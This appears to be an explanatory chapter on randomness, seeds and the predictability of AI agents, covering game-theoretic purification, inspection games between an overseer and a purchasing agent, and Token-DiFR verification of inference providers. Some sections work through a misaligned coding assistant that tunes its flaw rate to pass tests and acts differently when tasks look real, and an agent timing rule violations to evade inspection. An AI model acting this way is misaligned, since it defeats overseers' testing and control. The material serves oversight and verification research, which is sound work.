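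### When seeing the draw hurts

So far, knowing the draw has been more useful than knowing the odds, but a player who can see the draw may also learn things that should stay secret. The 2023 paper describes a joint project that earns Alice and Bob 100 each. Bob puts his share in an account protected by a four-letter password. Alice could try to guess it, but there are 456,976 possibilities and a wrong guess sends her to jail. If she can easily predict Bob's choices, she can predict the password too. Bob foresees the theft and refuses the project, so neither of them earns the 100.

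If Alice can learn only the odds, she finds out that Bob picks his password at random, which doesn't help her guess it. In 2024, Kovařík and colleagues formalized this in a theorem by adding a password to the partial-trust game, along with an option for each player to refuse to play. Three possible passwords are enough to make random guessing lose money on average, provided that a wrong guess costs Alice twice what a right one earns. Access to the odds then creates an equilibrium that is better for both players than any without simulation. If access to the draw is cheap, Bob almost always refuses to play, which leaves both players worse off than if Alice had refused.

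The same danger arises if a purchasing agent uses one seed for everything. A company that disclosed the seed to reassure a supplier would also reveal anything else the agent had generated from it, such as passwords or a random choice of which deliveries to inspect.

In zero-sum games, only the player who sees the draw can benefit. The 2023 paper gives the example of a guessing game in which two players each pick a whole number from 1 to *N*. The guesser wins 1 if the numbers match and loses 1 if they don't. With *N* = 10 and random picks, the guesser loses 0.8 a round on average. A guesser who can see the other player's draw wins 1 every round, before any fee for the prediction, and the other player goes from gaining 0.8 to losing 1. Kovařík and colleagues prove that in every zero-sum game, a player whose draw can be predicted does no better than in ordinary equilibrium play.

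Publishing the odds is safer than publishing the draw. The 2024 paper shows that every equilibrium of a game remains one when a player can pay to learn the other's odds, because in equilibrium that player already expects them. A player in matching pennies who picks heads or tails at random with equal probability can therefore let the opponent read its code.

A language model may not produce those odds by itself. *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (2025) tests models in games such as rock-paper-scissors and finds that training a model to be a helpful assistant also makes it worse at being random. An opponent who knew such a model's uneven odds could exploit them without seeing any draw. The paper also notes that ordinary software already generates random numbers well. An agent that calls such a tool can play the right odds, but the draw then comes from the tool's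 generator, so the seed used for sampling no longer reveals it.

The ability to predict can even hurt the player who has it. In one game from the 2023 paper, Bob always prefers Left to Right if Alice's action is fixed. Alice therefore plays Down, and she gets 2 while Bob gets 1. If she can see Bob's choice before she moves, Bob can play Right, knowing that her best reply is then Up, which gives her 1 and him 2. A supplier known to predict a buyer's agent perfectly could likewise be pushed into a worse deal. The buyer would send an agent that accepts only a low price, and the supplier would see that holding out is pointless.

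### When the agent's odds respond to testing

Estimating an agent's odds from test runs raises the shading problem in another form, because a sophisticated model might behave as if it had chosen its odds with the test in mind. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) works through an example in which a company runs a coding assistant on 1,000 tests, releases it only if it never inserts a security flaw, and then uses it 10,000 times.

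If a misaligned assistant had a fixed 1 per cent chance of inserting a flaw, it would pass all the tests less than once in 20,000 attempts. Now suppose instead that its policy maximises the expected number of flaws after release, and that it cannot tell tests from real use. With a flaw rate of *p*, that number is

(1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰ × 10,000*p*

The maximum is at *p* = 1/1,001. At this rate, the assistant passes all the tests about 37 per cent of the time and then inserts about ten flaws.

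The tests are still valuable. They catch the assistant 63 per cent of the time and reduce the number of flaws it inserts from a possible 10,000 to ten. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) describes the same effect, in which repeated tests give even a misaligned agent an incentive to behave well most of the time. But extra tests mainly lower the rate at which the assistant inserts flaws and hardly improve detection. With 10,000 tests, the best rate for the assistant would be about 1 in 10,000. It would still pass 37 per cent of the time and would then insert about one flaw.

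In this case the odds would be more useful to the company than a thousand draws. If the company could compute the probability of a flaw directly from the weights and found that it was 1 in 1,001, it would catch the assistant before any flaw appeared. But the code is thousands of tokens long, so the company can only estimate that probability from samples.

The result also depends on the tests being indistinguishable from real use. If some real tasks contain a clear sign that they are real, the assistant can insert flaws only in those tasks. Kovařík, Petersen and their co-authors show that running more tests then makes no difference.

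### Choosing between the odds and the draw

When the odds are fixed, anyone who knows them can calculate what the draw would be worth before trying to get it. The 2023 paper defines this value as

Σ *P*(action) × (best payoff against that action) − (best payoff against the odds)

Suppose the supplier earns 8 if it reserves stock for the purchasing agent and the agent accepts, loses 10 if the agent declines, and gets nothing if it doesn't reserve. At a 0.7 probability of acceptance, reserving earns 2.6 on average. If the supplier knew the draw and reserved only when the agent was going to accept, it would earn 5.6 on average, so knowing the draw is worth 3. At a probability of 0.99, it is worth only 0.1, because it would rarely change the supplier's decision. Knowing the draw is worth the most, about 4.4, when the probability is about 0.56, where reserving and not reserving earn the same on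 average.

This calculation fails if the owner can profit by shifting the odds after learning how the other side will use them. An agent that accepts with probability 0.7 today may accept with probability 0.56 tomorrow if its owner discovers that the supplier reserves stock at any probability above that. The other side then needs the draw, a binding threshold, or an option like partial trust that penalizes such shifts.

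An overseer also needs the draw when an action is irreversible. Suppose each run of an agent earns a company 50 dollars and has a 1 in 10,000 chance of placing an unauthorised order. If the company can cancel the order for 1,000 dollars, the expected loss is 10 cents a run, and a check that costs 2 dollars isn't worth it. If the order would cost a million dollars and the company could not cancel it, the expected loss is 100 dollars a run. The company should not run the agent on the odds alone, but with a reliable check it earns almost 48 dollars a run. Such a check needs no seed, because the overseer can inspect the chosen action before the agent carries it out.

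The odds are usually enough for an overseer or lender who deals with the same policy many times in small amounts. If a robot's cooperation rate stays at 90 per cent, a single loan of 100,000 dollars earns Alice 8,000 dollars on average but has a 10 per cent chance of losing everything. A hundred loans of 1,000 dollars each earn the same total on average, with about a 2 per cent chance of an overall loss. Knowing each draw would still earn her more, since she could skip the bad loans, but she can be reasonably safe without knowing it.

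This works only if the hundred draws are independent. If the robot is a language model that receives the same request each time and its server always starts from the same seed, all hundred loans depend on the same draw, and Alice again has a 10 per cent chance of losing everything.

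## Harsanyi purification and other private information that does the work of randomness

A player in a mixed equilibrium has no incentive to stick to the equilibrium probabilities. In matching pennies, for example, either player could always choose heads and do just as well on average, as long as the other kept choosing heads or tails with equal probability.

Some of game theorists' answers to this puzzle also matter for prediction because they replace the random number generator with private information, which can keep an agent unpredictable even after its owner publishes the seed.

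### An inspection game

Suppose the purchasing agent can further its own goals by breaking the company's spending rules. For each order, the agent either violates the rules or complies, and an overseer either inspects the order or doesn't. Neither knows the other's choice in advance. An inspection lowers the overseer's payoff by 1 and prevents any harm. A violation that escapes inspection lowers the overseer's payoff by 5 and raises the agent's by 1, while a caught violation lowers the agent's by 3. The table gives the overseer's payoff and then the agent's.

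| | Agent violates | Agent complies |
|---|---|---|
| Overseer inspects | −1, −3 | −1, 0 |
| Overseer doesn't inspect | −5, 1 | 0, 0 |

No pair of fixed choices is stable. If the agent always violates, the overseer should always inspect, and the agent should then comply. Inspecting a compliant agent is wasteful, so the overseer should stop, and the agent should then violate again.

Let *v* be the probability of a violation and *i* the probability of an inspection. Compared with doing nothing, each side gains on average:

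inspecting: 5*v* − 1

violating: (1 − *i*) − 3*i* = 1 − 4*i*

The only equilibrium is where both gains are zero, with *v* at 20 per cent and *i* at 25 per cent. The agent then expects 0 whether it complies, always violates or mixes the two, so it is hard to see why it would randomise at all. It is also hard to see why it would choose 20 per cent, which doesn't depend on its own payoffs and is the rate that makes the overseer indifferent between inspecting and not inspecting.

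### Harsanyi's answer

In 1973 the economist John Harsanyi proposed treating the payoffs in such a table as approximate. Each player also has small private reasons to prefer one action over the other. For example, the overseer's staff may be busy, which makes an inspection a little more burdensome, or an order may be unusually important to the agent's goals.

Let *a* be the overseer's extra gain from inspecting and *b* the agent's extra gain from violating. Each side knows its own number exactly. About the other's, it knows only that every value between −*e* and *e* is equally likely. The two numbers are independent, and new ones arise for every order. Now each side makes a definite choice:

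the overseer inspects if *a* > 1 − 5*v*

the agent violates if *b* > 4*i* − 1

The right-hand sides are the cut-offs. A number spread evenly from −*e* to *e* lies above a cut-off *x* with probability (*e* − *x*)/2*e*, so the two rules produce these odds:

*i* = (*e* − 1 + 5*v*) / 2*e*

*v* = (*e* + 1 − 4*i*) / 2*e*

Solving the two equations together gives

*v* = (2 − *e* + *e*²) / (10 + 2*e*²)

*i* = (5 + 3*e* + 2*e*²) / (20 + 4*e*²)

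| *e* | Overseer's cut-off | Agent's cut-off | Violations | Inspections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.167 | 0.333 | 16.7% | 33.3% |
| 0.1 | 0.047 | 0.062 | 19.1% | 26.5% |
| 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.006 | 19.9% | 25.2% |
| Approaching 0 | 0 | 0 | 20% | 25% |

With *e* at 0.1, an agent whose private number is 0.08 violates, and one whose number is 0.05 complies. Neither agent flips a coin or is indifferent between the two choices. The overseer, who can't see the number, faces a 19.1 per cent chance of a violation. As the private numbers shrink, the odds approach those of the original mixed equilibrium. Game theorists call this purification, because definite choices (pure strategies) that depend on private information reproduce the odds of a mixed strategy.

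The table also shows why violations stay below 20 per cent and inspections above 25 per cent. To violate less than half the time, the agent must prefer on average to comply, so inspections must be slightly more frequent than the rate that would leave it indifferent. Likewise, an overseer who inspects only about a quarter of the time must prefer on average not to inspect, so violations must be less frequent than the rate that would leave the overseer indifferent.

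The motive that Harsanyi supplies is weak when the private reasons are small, and it depends on each side knowing the other's odds very accurately. With *e* at 0.1, an agent that believed the inspection rate was 26 per cent instead of 26.5 would lower its cut-off to 0.04 and violate 30 per cent of the time. With *e* at 0.01, underestimating the rate by half a percentage point would make it violate every time. Purification shows that the equilibrium odds are consistent with definite choices, but not that real players will arrive at those odds.

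### The theorem and its conditions

Harsanyi's theorem covers games with any finite number of players and actions. For every combination of actions, each player's payoff changes by a small random amount that only that player sees. These disturbances must be independent between players. They must also follow a continuous distribution, so that an exact tie between two actions has probability zero. The theorem then has two parts:

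1. The disturbed game has equilibria in pure strategies, and in them almost every player has a single best action, given its private disturbance.
2. As the disturbances shrink to nothing, some of these equilibria approach any given regular equilibrium of the original game.

An equilibrium is regular, roughly, if a small change in the payoffs moves it only slightly. Harsanyi showed that every equilibrium is regular in almost all games, meaning that a game with random real numbers as payoffs has zero probability of being an exception.

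The second part applies to every equilibrium of such a game, which limits its use for prediction. Suppose two players each earn 2 if they meet at place A, 1 if they meet at place B, and nothing if they miss each other. In equilibrium, both always go to A, both always go to B, or each goes to A a third of the time. With small independent disturbances, the game has an equilibrium near each one. An observer who knew all the payoffs and the distribution of the disturbances would still not know how likely each player is to go to A.

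Exceptions to "almost all" are easy to construct. Bhaskar, Mailath and Morris (2013), in *A Foundation for Markov Equilibria in Sequential Games with Finite Social Memory*, give a player two actions with identical consequences. The probability of each action then depends entirely on the disturbances, however small they are. Language models often face such choices. For example, "We accept" and "Accepted" have the same effect on an order, so we can't predict from payoffs how often an agent will use each.

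### Private signals that do not affect payoffs

Private information can produce the same odds without giving anyone a reason to prefer one action. Suppose the overseer and the agent each privately see their own number, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, that has no effect on anyone's payoffs. The overseer inspects when its number is below 0.25, and the agent violates when its number is below 0.2.

Radner and Rosenthal proved a general result of this kind in *Private Information and Pure-Strategy Equilibria* (1982). A game with finitely many players and moves has a pure-strategy equilibrium if each player sees a private signal that is atomless, meaning that no single value has positive probability, and independent of everything the other players observe and of their payoffs. Robert Aumann and four co-authors relaxed these conditions a year later in *Approximate Purification of Mixed Strategies*.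 They showed that a player can usually replace a mixed strategy with a pure one that changes each player's expected payoff by at most a small amount, whatever the others do.

Such a signal may be part of information that a player has for other reasons. Podczeck and Greinecker, in *Purification and roulette wheels*, show that when private information is extremely dispersed, it can contain a randomising device unrelated to payoffs. For instance, a company's sales records matter to its purchasing decisions, but the last digits of yesterday's total are effectively random and irrelevant to payoffs.

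These results solve only half of the original puzzle. Players no longer need to randomize, but an agent that sees 0.1 and is supposed to violate still expects 0 from either action, so it would lose nothing by complying. Under Harsanyi's disturbances, almost every player would lose something by switching.

A seed is a signal that doesn't affect payoffs, so it produces the odds without giving the agent a motive to follow them. This doesn't matter much for a language model, because a fixed sampler selects each token whether or not the result serves the model's goals. A person who had privately decided to follow a coin flip could ignore the result, but the sampler always uses its random draw. The model can reconsider in later tokens, if any remain before it acts, but the same sampler selects those too.

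### Odds that the other side might find out

The sampler makes the agent follow its policy, but someone or something had to set that policy, whether through training, instructions or the choice of temperature. When the overseer inspects 25 per cent of orders, every policy earns the agent 0 on average, so the agent's payoff still gives no motive for setting one policy rather than another.

Reny and Robson (2004), in *Reinterpreting Mixed Strategy Equilibria*, offer a motive for randomizing that suits an agent whose weights are known. In their model, a player's private information is the probability it assigns to its opponent having "found out" its mixed strategy. An opponent who has found it out knows the probability of each action but not which action will be drawn.

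In a simplified version of the inspection game, suppose whoever sets the agent's policy thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that the overseer has calculated the agent's odds of violating from the weights, and otherwise expects inspections at the usual rate. If the overseer doesn't know the odds, every policy earns 0. If the overseer does know them, violating 19 per cent of the time brings no inspections and earns 0.19, while violating 21 per cent of the time brings an inspection every time and loses 0.63. The best policy is to violate just under 20 per cent of the time, and it would still be the best if the chance that the overseer knew the odds were one in a million.

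The same reasoning applies to an overseer whose inspection rate the agent might have learned. An agent that knew the rate would comply if it was just above 25 per cent and violate every time if it was just below.

Reny and Robson prove that, except in special cases, this kind of uncertainty can approximate any regular equilibrium of a two-player game, with almost every player strictly preferring its own policy. They interpret the odds an opponent faces as a combination of deliberate randomisation and the opponent's uncertainty about which odds the player chose. Deliberate randomisation is always part of that combination when best replies form a cycle, as they do between inspecting and violating. This interpretation revives John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's older view that players randomise to conceal what they will do.

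Their account fits open-weight models better than Harsanyi's does. Outsiders can estimate such a model's odds, so its owner has a practical reason to get those odds right and to keep the random draw hidden.

### Where purification fails

Repeated games can have mixed equilibria that small private disturbances destroy. The main example in Bhaskar, Mailath and Morris's 2013 paper is a chain store that faces a different potential competitor each period. If the competitor enters, the store can accommodate it or fight it. Each competitor knows only what happened in the previous period, while the store remembers everything.

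Suppose the store earns 1 in a period without entry and 0 if it accommodates, loses 1 if it fights, and values each period 10 per cent less than the one before. In one mixed equilibrium, the store would fight half the time if a competitor entered, which leaves each competitor indifferent about entering. Competitors stay out after a fight or a period without entry, but enter 56 per cent of the time after an accommodation, which is just enough to make the store indifferent between fighting and accommodating. No competitor enters on the equilibrium path.

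Suppose each side now has small independent disturbances in every period. The next competitor won't know what happened before the current period, so the store has no reason to base its response on that. The current competitor therefore expects the same response whether the store fought or accommodated last time. Without disturbances, it was indifferent and could enter more often after an accommodation. With them, it almost always has a strict preference, which is the same whatever the store did last time. Fighting then deters nobody, so the store accommodates and every competitor enters, however small the disturbances are.

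Bhaskar and colleagues generalise this to games in which one player moves at a time and all players except possibly one have a limited view of the past. In such games, an equilibrium can survive the disturbances only if behaviour depends only on circumstances that affect payoffs. The failure of other equilibria is a strong one because they fail even when the distribution of the disturbances is tailored to them, whereas Harsanyi's theorem works for all suitable distributions. The failure does depend on limited memory, since the same equilibrium could be purified if the competitors could see the whole past.

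The same three economists had found a similar result for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players do well by cooperating but each gains in any single round by defecting. *Purification in the Infinitely-Repeated Prisoners’ Dilemma* (2006) studies mixed equilibria in which players react only to the previous round. For almost all distributions of the disturbances, players who remember only that round can't reproduce the odds by definite choices. Players with unlimited memory can if the equilibrium gives every action some probability. In 2013 it was still an open question whether a longer but finite memory would be enough.

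Disturbances also affect what an observer can infer from an unexpected move. In *Extensive Games with Randomly Disturbed Payoffs*, Bhaskar and Stinchcombe (2024) consider the centipede game, in which two players take turns choosing to stop or continue. Reasoning backwards from the last move shows that the first player should stop at once. If she continues instead, the second player can't be confident that she will stop on her next turn, even when the disturbances are tiny and independent.

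A language model can still randomise despite these failures. Its weights can set the odds of entry at 56 per cent after one history and 0 after another, and its seed determines the draw. The results are more useful to an overseer as a clue to what causes an agent's behaviour. If an agent with a short memory changes its odds in response to past events that no longer affect anyone's payoffs, small private motives that vary independently from one occasion to the next are a poor explanation. Better explanations are that a sampler is following odds fixed for each history, or that the agent has a longer record that the overseer doesn't know about.

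### What a revealed seed leaves hidden

Suppose the owner of a purchasing agent publishes its seed, or runs it at a temperature of 0. Every morning, the owner sends the agent a private price limit, and the agent accepts any offer at or below the limit. The supplier knows only that the limit is equally likely to be anywhere between 93 and 103 dollars. From the supplier's point of view, the agent accepts an offer of 96 dollars with a probability of 0.7. Knowing the seed doesn't help the supplier predict the agent's choice, because the choice depends only on the offer and the limit.

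The price limit resembles one of Harsanyi's disturbances because it gives the agent a reason to choose as it does. An owner could get the same probability of acceptance from information that doesn't affect payoffs. For example, the agent might keep a secret string of characters in its memory, use a software tool to hash it together with the offer number, and accept if the result falls in the lowest 70 per cent of possible values. The probability of acceptance is still 0.7, and the seed plays no part in the choice.

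Private information can keep an agent unpredictable only as long as its choices don't reveal that information, so the two methods differ when the supplier tries again. If the agent turns down 96 dollars, its limit must be between 93 and 96, so it will accept 95 with a probability of only one third. After a few more offers, the supplier will know the limit almost exactly. The hash, by contrast, gives a fresh result for each offer number, and earlier results reveal nothing useful about the next one as long as the string stays secret and is too long to guess.

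Both the price limit and the secret string are part of the context. An overseer who has the whole context and the seed can compute the agent's choice, apart from hardware noise, but a supplier who sees only its own messages with the agent can't. The overseer can't compute the choice either if part of the context doesn't exist yet, for example if the agent will look up tomorrow's exchange rate before it decides.

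### A checklist of other private inputs

An overseer who wants to predict an agent should look for each of the following, and so should a counterpart whom the agent's owner has promised full disclosure.

| Private input | How a choice can depend on it | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions and messages | A price limit, or a remark from another agent | Log the full context, including messages between agents |
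| Memory and files | A stored string, or a count of past dealings | Copy them before each run and restore them for the replay |
| Tool results and retrieved documents | A stock level, exchange rate or search result | Save what the tool returned, since a second call may return something else |
| Clock times | A date in the instructions, or the time at which a tool ran | Record every time in the context and replay with the same ones |
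| Identifiers | An order, customer or session number | Replace them with other values of the same form |
| Other random sources | A random-number tool, or another model's sampled answer | List the tools that use randomness and log their output |
| Reasoning that the provider withholds | An intermediate choice that settles the final one | Get the raw text from the provider, or treat the replay as incomplete |

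Logging shows which inputs the agent had, but not which ones affected its choice. To find out, the overseer can replace one input at a time and replay the run with the same random numbers, as in the earlier test of a supplier's name.

Trying only a few replacement values for an input can miss that the agent's choice depends on it. If 5 per cent of order numbers would change the choice, it takes about 60 random replacements to have a 95 per cent chance of finding one, by the rule of three. Changing one input at a time can also miss a rule that requires two conditions together, such as a large order late in the month.

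When the choice does change, the overseer shouldn't assume that someone designed it that way. If two actions are nearly tied, changing the order number may switch the model's choice, even at a temperature of 0. The choice then looks random to a supplier who doesn't know the order number.

### Inputs that are too coarse or too widely known

A private input with few possible values cannot always replace a seed, because it can produce only a few different probabilities. With a hidden yes-or-no flag whose values are equally likely, an agent can violate never, always or half the time, but not 20 per cent of the time. The day of the working week has five values, so it allows 20 per cent but not 25. With *m* equally likely values, the closest available probability is never more than 1/(2*m*) from the target, so the 60 seconds of a minute are enough to get within one percentage point. Every number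 in a computer has a limited number of digits, so the theorems that require an atomless signal apply only approximately.

An input with few possible values can also randomize only a few choices. A hidden weekday with five equally likely values contains 2.3 bits of entropy, and a choice with probabilities of 20% and 80% uses 0.72 bits, so the weekday can cover about three such choices. If an agent based a longer series on the same weekday, an observer who knew the rule could then work out the day and predict the remaining choices.

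The other weakness is that a player's signal may be correlated with what other people see. In *On the Approximate Purification of Mixed Strategies*, Hosoya and Yu (2021) require the signal to be conditionally atomless, meaning that no single value has positive probability even to someone who knows everything the other players observe. Without this condition, some mixed strategies have no close substitute among pure ones, even in games with few actions. Hosoya and Yu use the condition to extend the approximate result of 1983 to games with infinitely many possible actions, such as setting a price, and show that the pure strategy needs only finitely many of those actions.

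Clock times show the difference between an input that is private and one that only seems private. Suppose the overseer in the inspection game inspects every order that arrives in the first 15 seconds of a minute. That gives the correct rate of 25 per cent, but an agent that had a clock and had learned the rule could place its violations in the other 45 seconds and never be caught. If the agent can predict an order's arrival only to within 50 milliseconds, the overseer can inspect when the millisecond count is divisible by four. The agent then still faces about a one-in-four chance of inspection, even though it knows the minute and the second.

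Some correlation is therefore harmless if the rule uses fine enough details. Radner and Rosenthal illustrate the limits with a version of matching pennies in which each player sees a number between 0 and 1, and player 1's number is never larger than player 2's. If player 1 sees 0.6, she knows that player 2's number is between 0.6 and 1. To be unpredictable to her whatever she sees, player 2 would have to choose Head on exactly half of every interval that ends at 1. No rule that assigns either Head or Tail to each number can do that, but player 2 can come very close by dividing the range from 0 to 1 into a thousand equal strips and alternating between Head and Tail from one strip to the next.

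An input can also be private from each counterpart separately but not from all of them together. Suppose the purchasing agent adds the last two digits of the supplier's quote number to the last two digits of a warehouse's stock count, and accepts the quote if the last two digits of the sum are below 70. If both pairs of digits are evenly spread and independent, the supplier, who knows only the quote number, can predict only a 70% chance of acceptance, and so can the warehouse, which knows only the stock count. Hosoya and Yu show that a weaker condition of this kind, which compares a player's signal with those of the other players one at a time, is enough to replace a mixed-strategy equilibrium with an approximate pure-strategy one. That equilibrium assumes that the other players act separately. If the supplier and the warehouse know the rule and share their numbers, they can predict whether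 the agent will accept each quote.

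## Verifying afterwards that the stated seed and settings were used

An overseer who replays a run usually relies on the provider's own log, which may be wrong. The provider might have served a compressed model to save money, used a different temperature, or unknowingly run a faulty sampler. Karvonen and colleagues cite a test by Moonshot AI, the developer of the open-weight model Kimi K2. Some companies serving that model reached only 61 to 72 per cent similarity to a reference version on rough measures of how the model called tools.

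The overseer can compare the finished text with what the stated weights, settings and seed should have produced, allowing for the few tokens that differ even in honest runs because of rounding.

### Scoring each token

Token-DiFR, which Karvonen and colleagues introduced in November 2025, works in five steps:

1. The provider hands over the prompt, the finished text, the settings and the seed.
2. The verifier feeds the prompt and the text together through a trusted copy of the model, which gives the logits for every position in one pass.
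3. At each position, the verifier regenerates the noise from the seed, adds it to the logits as in the Gumbel-max trick, and finds the token with the highest total.
4. The verifier subtracts the claimed token's total from that highest total.
5. The verifier averages the differences over many tokens and compares the average with a threshold taken from honest runs.

For a claimed token *i* and the verifier's own choice *j*, the score is

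score = (*z*ⱼ + *T* · *g*ⱼ) − (*z*ᵢ + *T* · *g*ᵢ)

The score is zero if the two tokens are the same. Otherwise it measures how far the claimed token fell short.

Suppose the purchasing agent chooses between "accept", with a logit of 0.85, and "decline", with a logit of 0, at a temperature of 1. According to the log, it declined. If the seed gives noise of 0.2 for "accept" and 0.9 for "decline", the totals are 1.05 and 0.90. The verifier's calculation then selects "accept", but by only 0.15, so rounding might explain the mismatch with the log. If the noise is instead 1.4 and −0.2, the totals are 2.25 and −0.20. Rounding can't plausibly explain a gap of 2.45, so the seed, settings, weights or log must be wrong. A verifier without the seed could not tell these cases apart, because the agent declines 30 per cent of the time anyway.

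If top-k or top-p removes the claimed token from the verifier's candidates, the score is infinite, so Karvonen and colleagues cap it. For programs that use the inverse probability transform, they place a narrow bell curve around the random number *u* and measure how much of it covers the claimed token's interval. A token whose interval begins just beyond *u* scores well, and one further away scores badly.

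### Tests on three models

Karvonen and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Qwen3 30B in nine configurations each. The reference configuration ran vLLM in BF16 on an H200 chip, at a temperature of 1. Four honest variants changed the type of chip, the number of chips or the serving program. Four faulty variants each had one error: weights compressed to 4 bits, stored attention results compressed to 8 bits, a temperature of 1.1, or the wrong seed. The paper reports about a million tokens per configuration, though its tables list between 380,000 and 810,000.

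In honest runs of the two smaller models, about 99 per cent of tokens matched. For Qwen3 30B, the share ranged from 99.9 per cent on the verifier's exact set-up to 95 per cent with Hugging Face's library, so the paper's headline figure of over 98 per cent does not hold for every honest run. With the wrong seed, 76 to 85 per cent of tokens still matched, because much of any text is predictable. The scores separated honest runs from wrong-seed runs far better, averaging between 0.27 and 0.51 with the wrong seed and at most 0.02 in honest vLLM runs.

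The table shows results for Qwen3 30B, the hardest of the three models. Each number is the chance that a batch of tokens from the faulty configuration looks more suspicious than a batch from an honest one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Tokens in the batch | Wrong seed | 4-bit weights | 8-bit stored results | Temperature 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.871 | 0.707 | 0.593 | 0.505 |
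| 100 | 1.000 | 0.978 | 0.832 | 0.528 |
| 300 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.922 | 0.556 |
| 1,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.979 | 0.624 |
| 10,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.769 |

The paper's abstract highlights the result for 4-bit weights at 300 tokens, but an overseer who can tolerate few false alarms needs more text than that. On a stricter version of the measure, which allows the verifier to flag at most 1 per cent of honest batches, that result is 0.977, and the verifier cannot detect the wrong temperature even with 10,000 tokens.

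The formula shows why a wrong temperature is hard to detect. A provider that samples at temperature 1.1 instead of 1 multiplies the same noise by 1.1. If this changes the choice from *j* to *i*, then *z*ᵢ + 1.1*g*ᵢ is at least *z*ⱼ + 1.1*g*ⱼ, so the verifier's score is at most 0.1 · (*g*ᵢ − *g*ⱼ). Most noise values lie between −1 and 3, so the score rarely exceeds 0.4. Honest runs of Qwen3 30B on A100 chips scored above 0.61 on one token in a hundred, so an honest provider with older chips can look worse than one with the wrong temperature.

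When the verifier used the same chips and software as the provider, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect even this error. The verifier also has to decide which differences to accept as honest. Karvonen and colleagues left the Hugging Face runs of Qwen3 30B out of their main honest group because those runs differed from the reference about as much as the runs with 8-bit stored results did.

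Thousands of tokens are easy to collect from a busy service, and the verifier needs to check only a random sample. But a good average over 5,000 tokens is evidence only about the batch as a whole. An overseer investigating one short order can detect a large shortfall like the 2.45 above, but can't rule out a slightly wrong temperature.

### Why checking is easier than predicting

A verifier can use the recorded tokens as context at every position, while a supplier trying to predict the agent's reply has only its own predicted tokens, so it cannot recover from the first wrong one.

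At a 98 per cent match rate, a verifier finds about two mismatches in 100 tokens and can score the rest normally. The earlier calculation, which assumes independent errors, gives a forecaster only a 13 per cent chance of getting all 100 tokens right. The same calculation for the honest configurations of Qwen3 30B shows how much that chance depends on having the right machine.

| Provider's set-up, checked on one H200 with vLLM | Tokens that match | Chance of foreseeing 100 tokens |
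|---|---|---|
| The same | 99.9% | 90% |
| Four H200s sharing the work | 98% | 13% |
| One A100 | 97% | 5% |
| One H200 with Hugging Face's library | 95% | 0.6% |

Two measurements show the same drift without any sampling noise. *MarginGate* (2026) measured how often a different batch size changed a token when the preceding text was identical. The rate was between 0.32 and 1.27 per cent, depending on the model and the task. If errors were independent, a forecaster with the wrong batch size would predict 100 consecutive tokens correctly between 28 and 73 per cent of the time. *Vega-Fafnir* (2026) compared greedy texts of up to 128 tokens from the same model processing one token at a time and four at a time. Of 150 pairs, 90 differed, whereas 60 exact reruns produced no differences.

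A supplier may not need to predict the exact words, since many different replies lead to the same action. Even so, forecasts made from the seed can be less accurate than always guessing the likelier action. Suppose the agent reasons for 100 tokens before it decides and accepts with probability 0.7. The supplier predicts the whole text correctly 13 per cent of the time. In the other cases, if the predicted and actual decisions are independent, they match 58 per cent of the time. Overall, the supplier is right about 64 per cent of the time, compared with 70 per cent if it always guessed "accept". This estimate is pessimistic, because texts that diverge late share most of their reasoning. It still suggests that a supplier without a closely matching machine should compare its seed-based forecasts with forecasts based on the odds alone before relying on them.

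### A sampling bug

These checks target errors like the bug Anthropic disclosed in 2025, which blocked the most probable tokens. The fault was in how the service chose tokens from the network's output, so the network could have been working correctly.

In the earlier example with three options, the agent should accept with probability 0.665. If a bug blocks "accept", the agent takes whichever other option has the higher total. The average score is then −ln(1 − 0.665), or about 1.09 per decision, which is more than fifty times the averages in honest vLLM runs. A few dozen decisions would expose the bug. But if the verifier's copy had the same bug, every token would match and the check would miss it.

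A rare bug is harder to detect because averaging dilutes its effect. Karvonen and colleagues simulated a sampler that, 1 per cent of the time, ignored the model's probabilities and picked at random from the two most likely tokens. For Qwen3 30B on mixed hardware, they could not detect this from the average score. When they counted only scores above the 99.99th percentile, 10,000 tokens were enough to separate faulty batches from correct ones perfectly. They recommend running several such measures side by side.

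They did not test speculative decoding, a common speed-up in which a small model drafts tokens and the large model accepts or replaces them. To check a service that uses it, the verifier would need both models and a record of whether each token was a draft, a replacement or an extra token from the large model.

### What other checks prove

Other methods need no seed, or no access to the weights, but they support different conclusions.

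| Check | What a pass supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Distribution test | The answers have the right odds overall | Whether a particular draw was genuine |
| Cross-entropy | The tokens are about as probable, on average, as they should be | Whether the odds are right |
| Activation fingerprint | The stated model processed this text | Whether the model chose the words |
| Token-DiFR | The text follows from the stated weights, settings and seed, within rounding | Whether somebody picked the seed to get this text |
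| Zero-knowledge proof | The committed model carried out the specified calculation | Anything outside that calculation, which may include the sampling |

Distribution tests compare many answers from a service with many from a trusted copy of the model. The Rank-based Uniformity Test, for example, takes one answer from the service and typically 100 from the copy for each prompt, ranks the service's answer among the copy's, and checks whether the ranks are evenly spread across prompts. It could not reliably detect 8-bit compression in its developers' experiments. A test like this would also miss a provider that gave the purchasing agent's acceptances to favoured suppliers and its refusals to everyone else, as long as the overall acceptance rate stayed at 70 per cent.

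Cross-entropy is the average of −ln *p* over the recorded tokens, where *p* is the probability that the verifier's copy gives each one. Different behaviour can produce the same average. If the probabilities are 0.665 for accepting, 0.245 for negotiating and 0.090 for declining, an honest agent has a cross-entropy of 0.83, but so does an agent that accepts 57.5 per cent of the time, negotiates 42.5 per cent of the time and never declines. The average also depends on the subject, since a list of consecutive numbers is more predictable than a list of random ones.

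A provider can also adjust the temperature to offset the effect of compression on average cross-entropy. Compressing Llama 3.1 8B to 4 bits raised its cross-entropy from 0.50 to 0.56, but lowering the temperature to 0.89 reduced it to 0.46. The cross-entropy test then did little better than chance, while Token-DiFR still detected the compression. Even without this adjustment, the cross-entropy test needs roughly five to ten times as much text as Token-DiFR to detect compression. But it did detect the temperature of 1.1 that Token-DiFR missed on mixed hardware, because a higher temperature makes improbable tokens more common.

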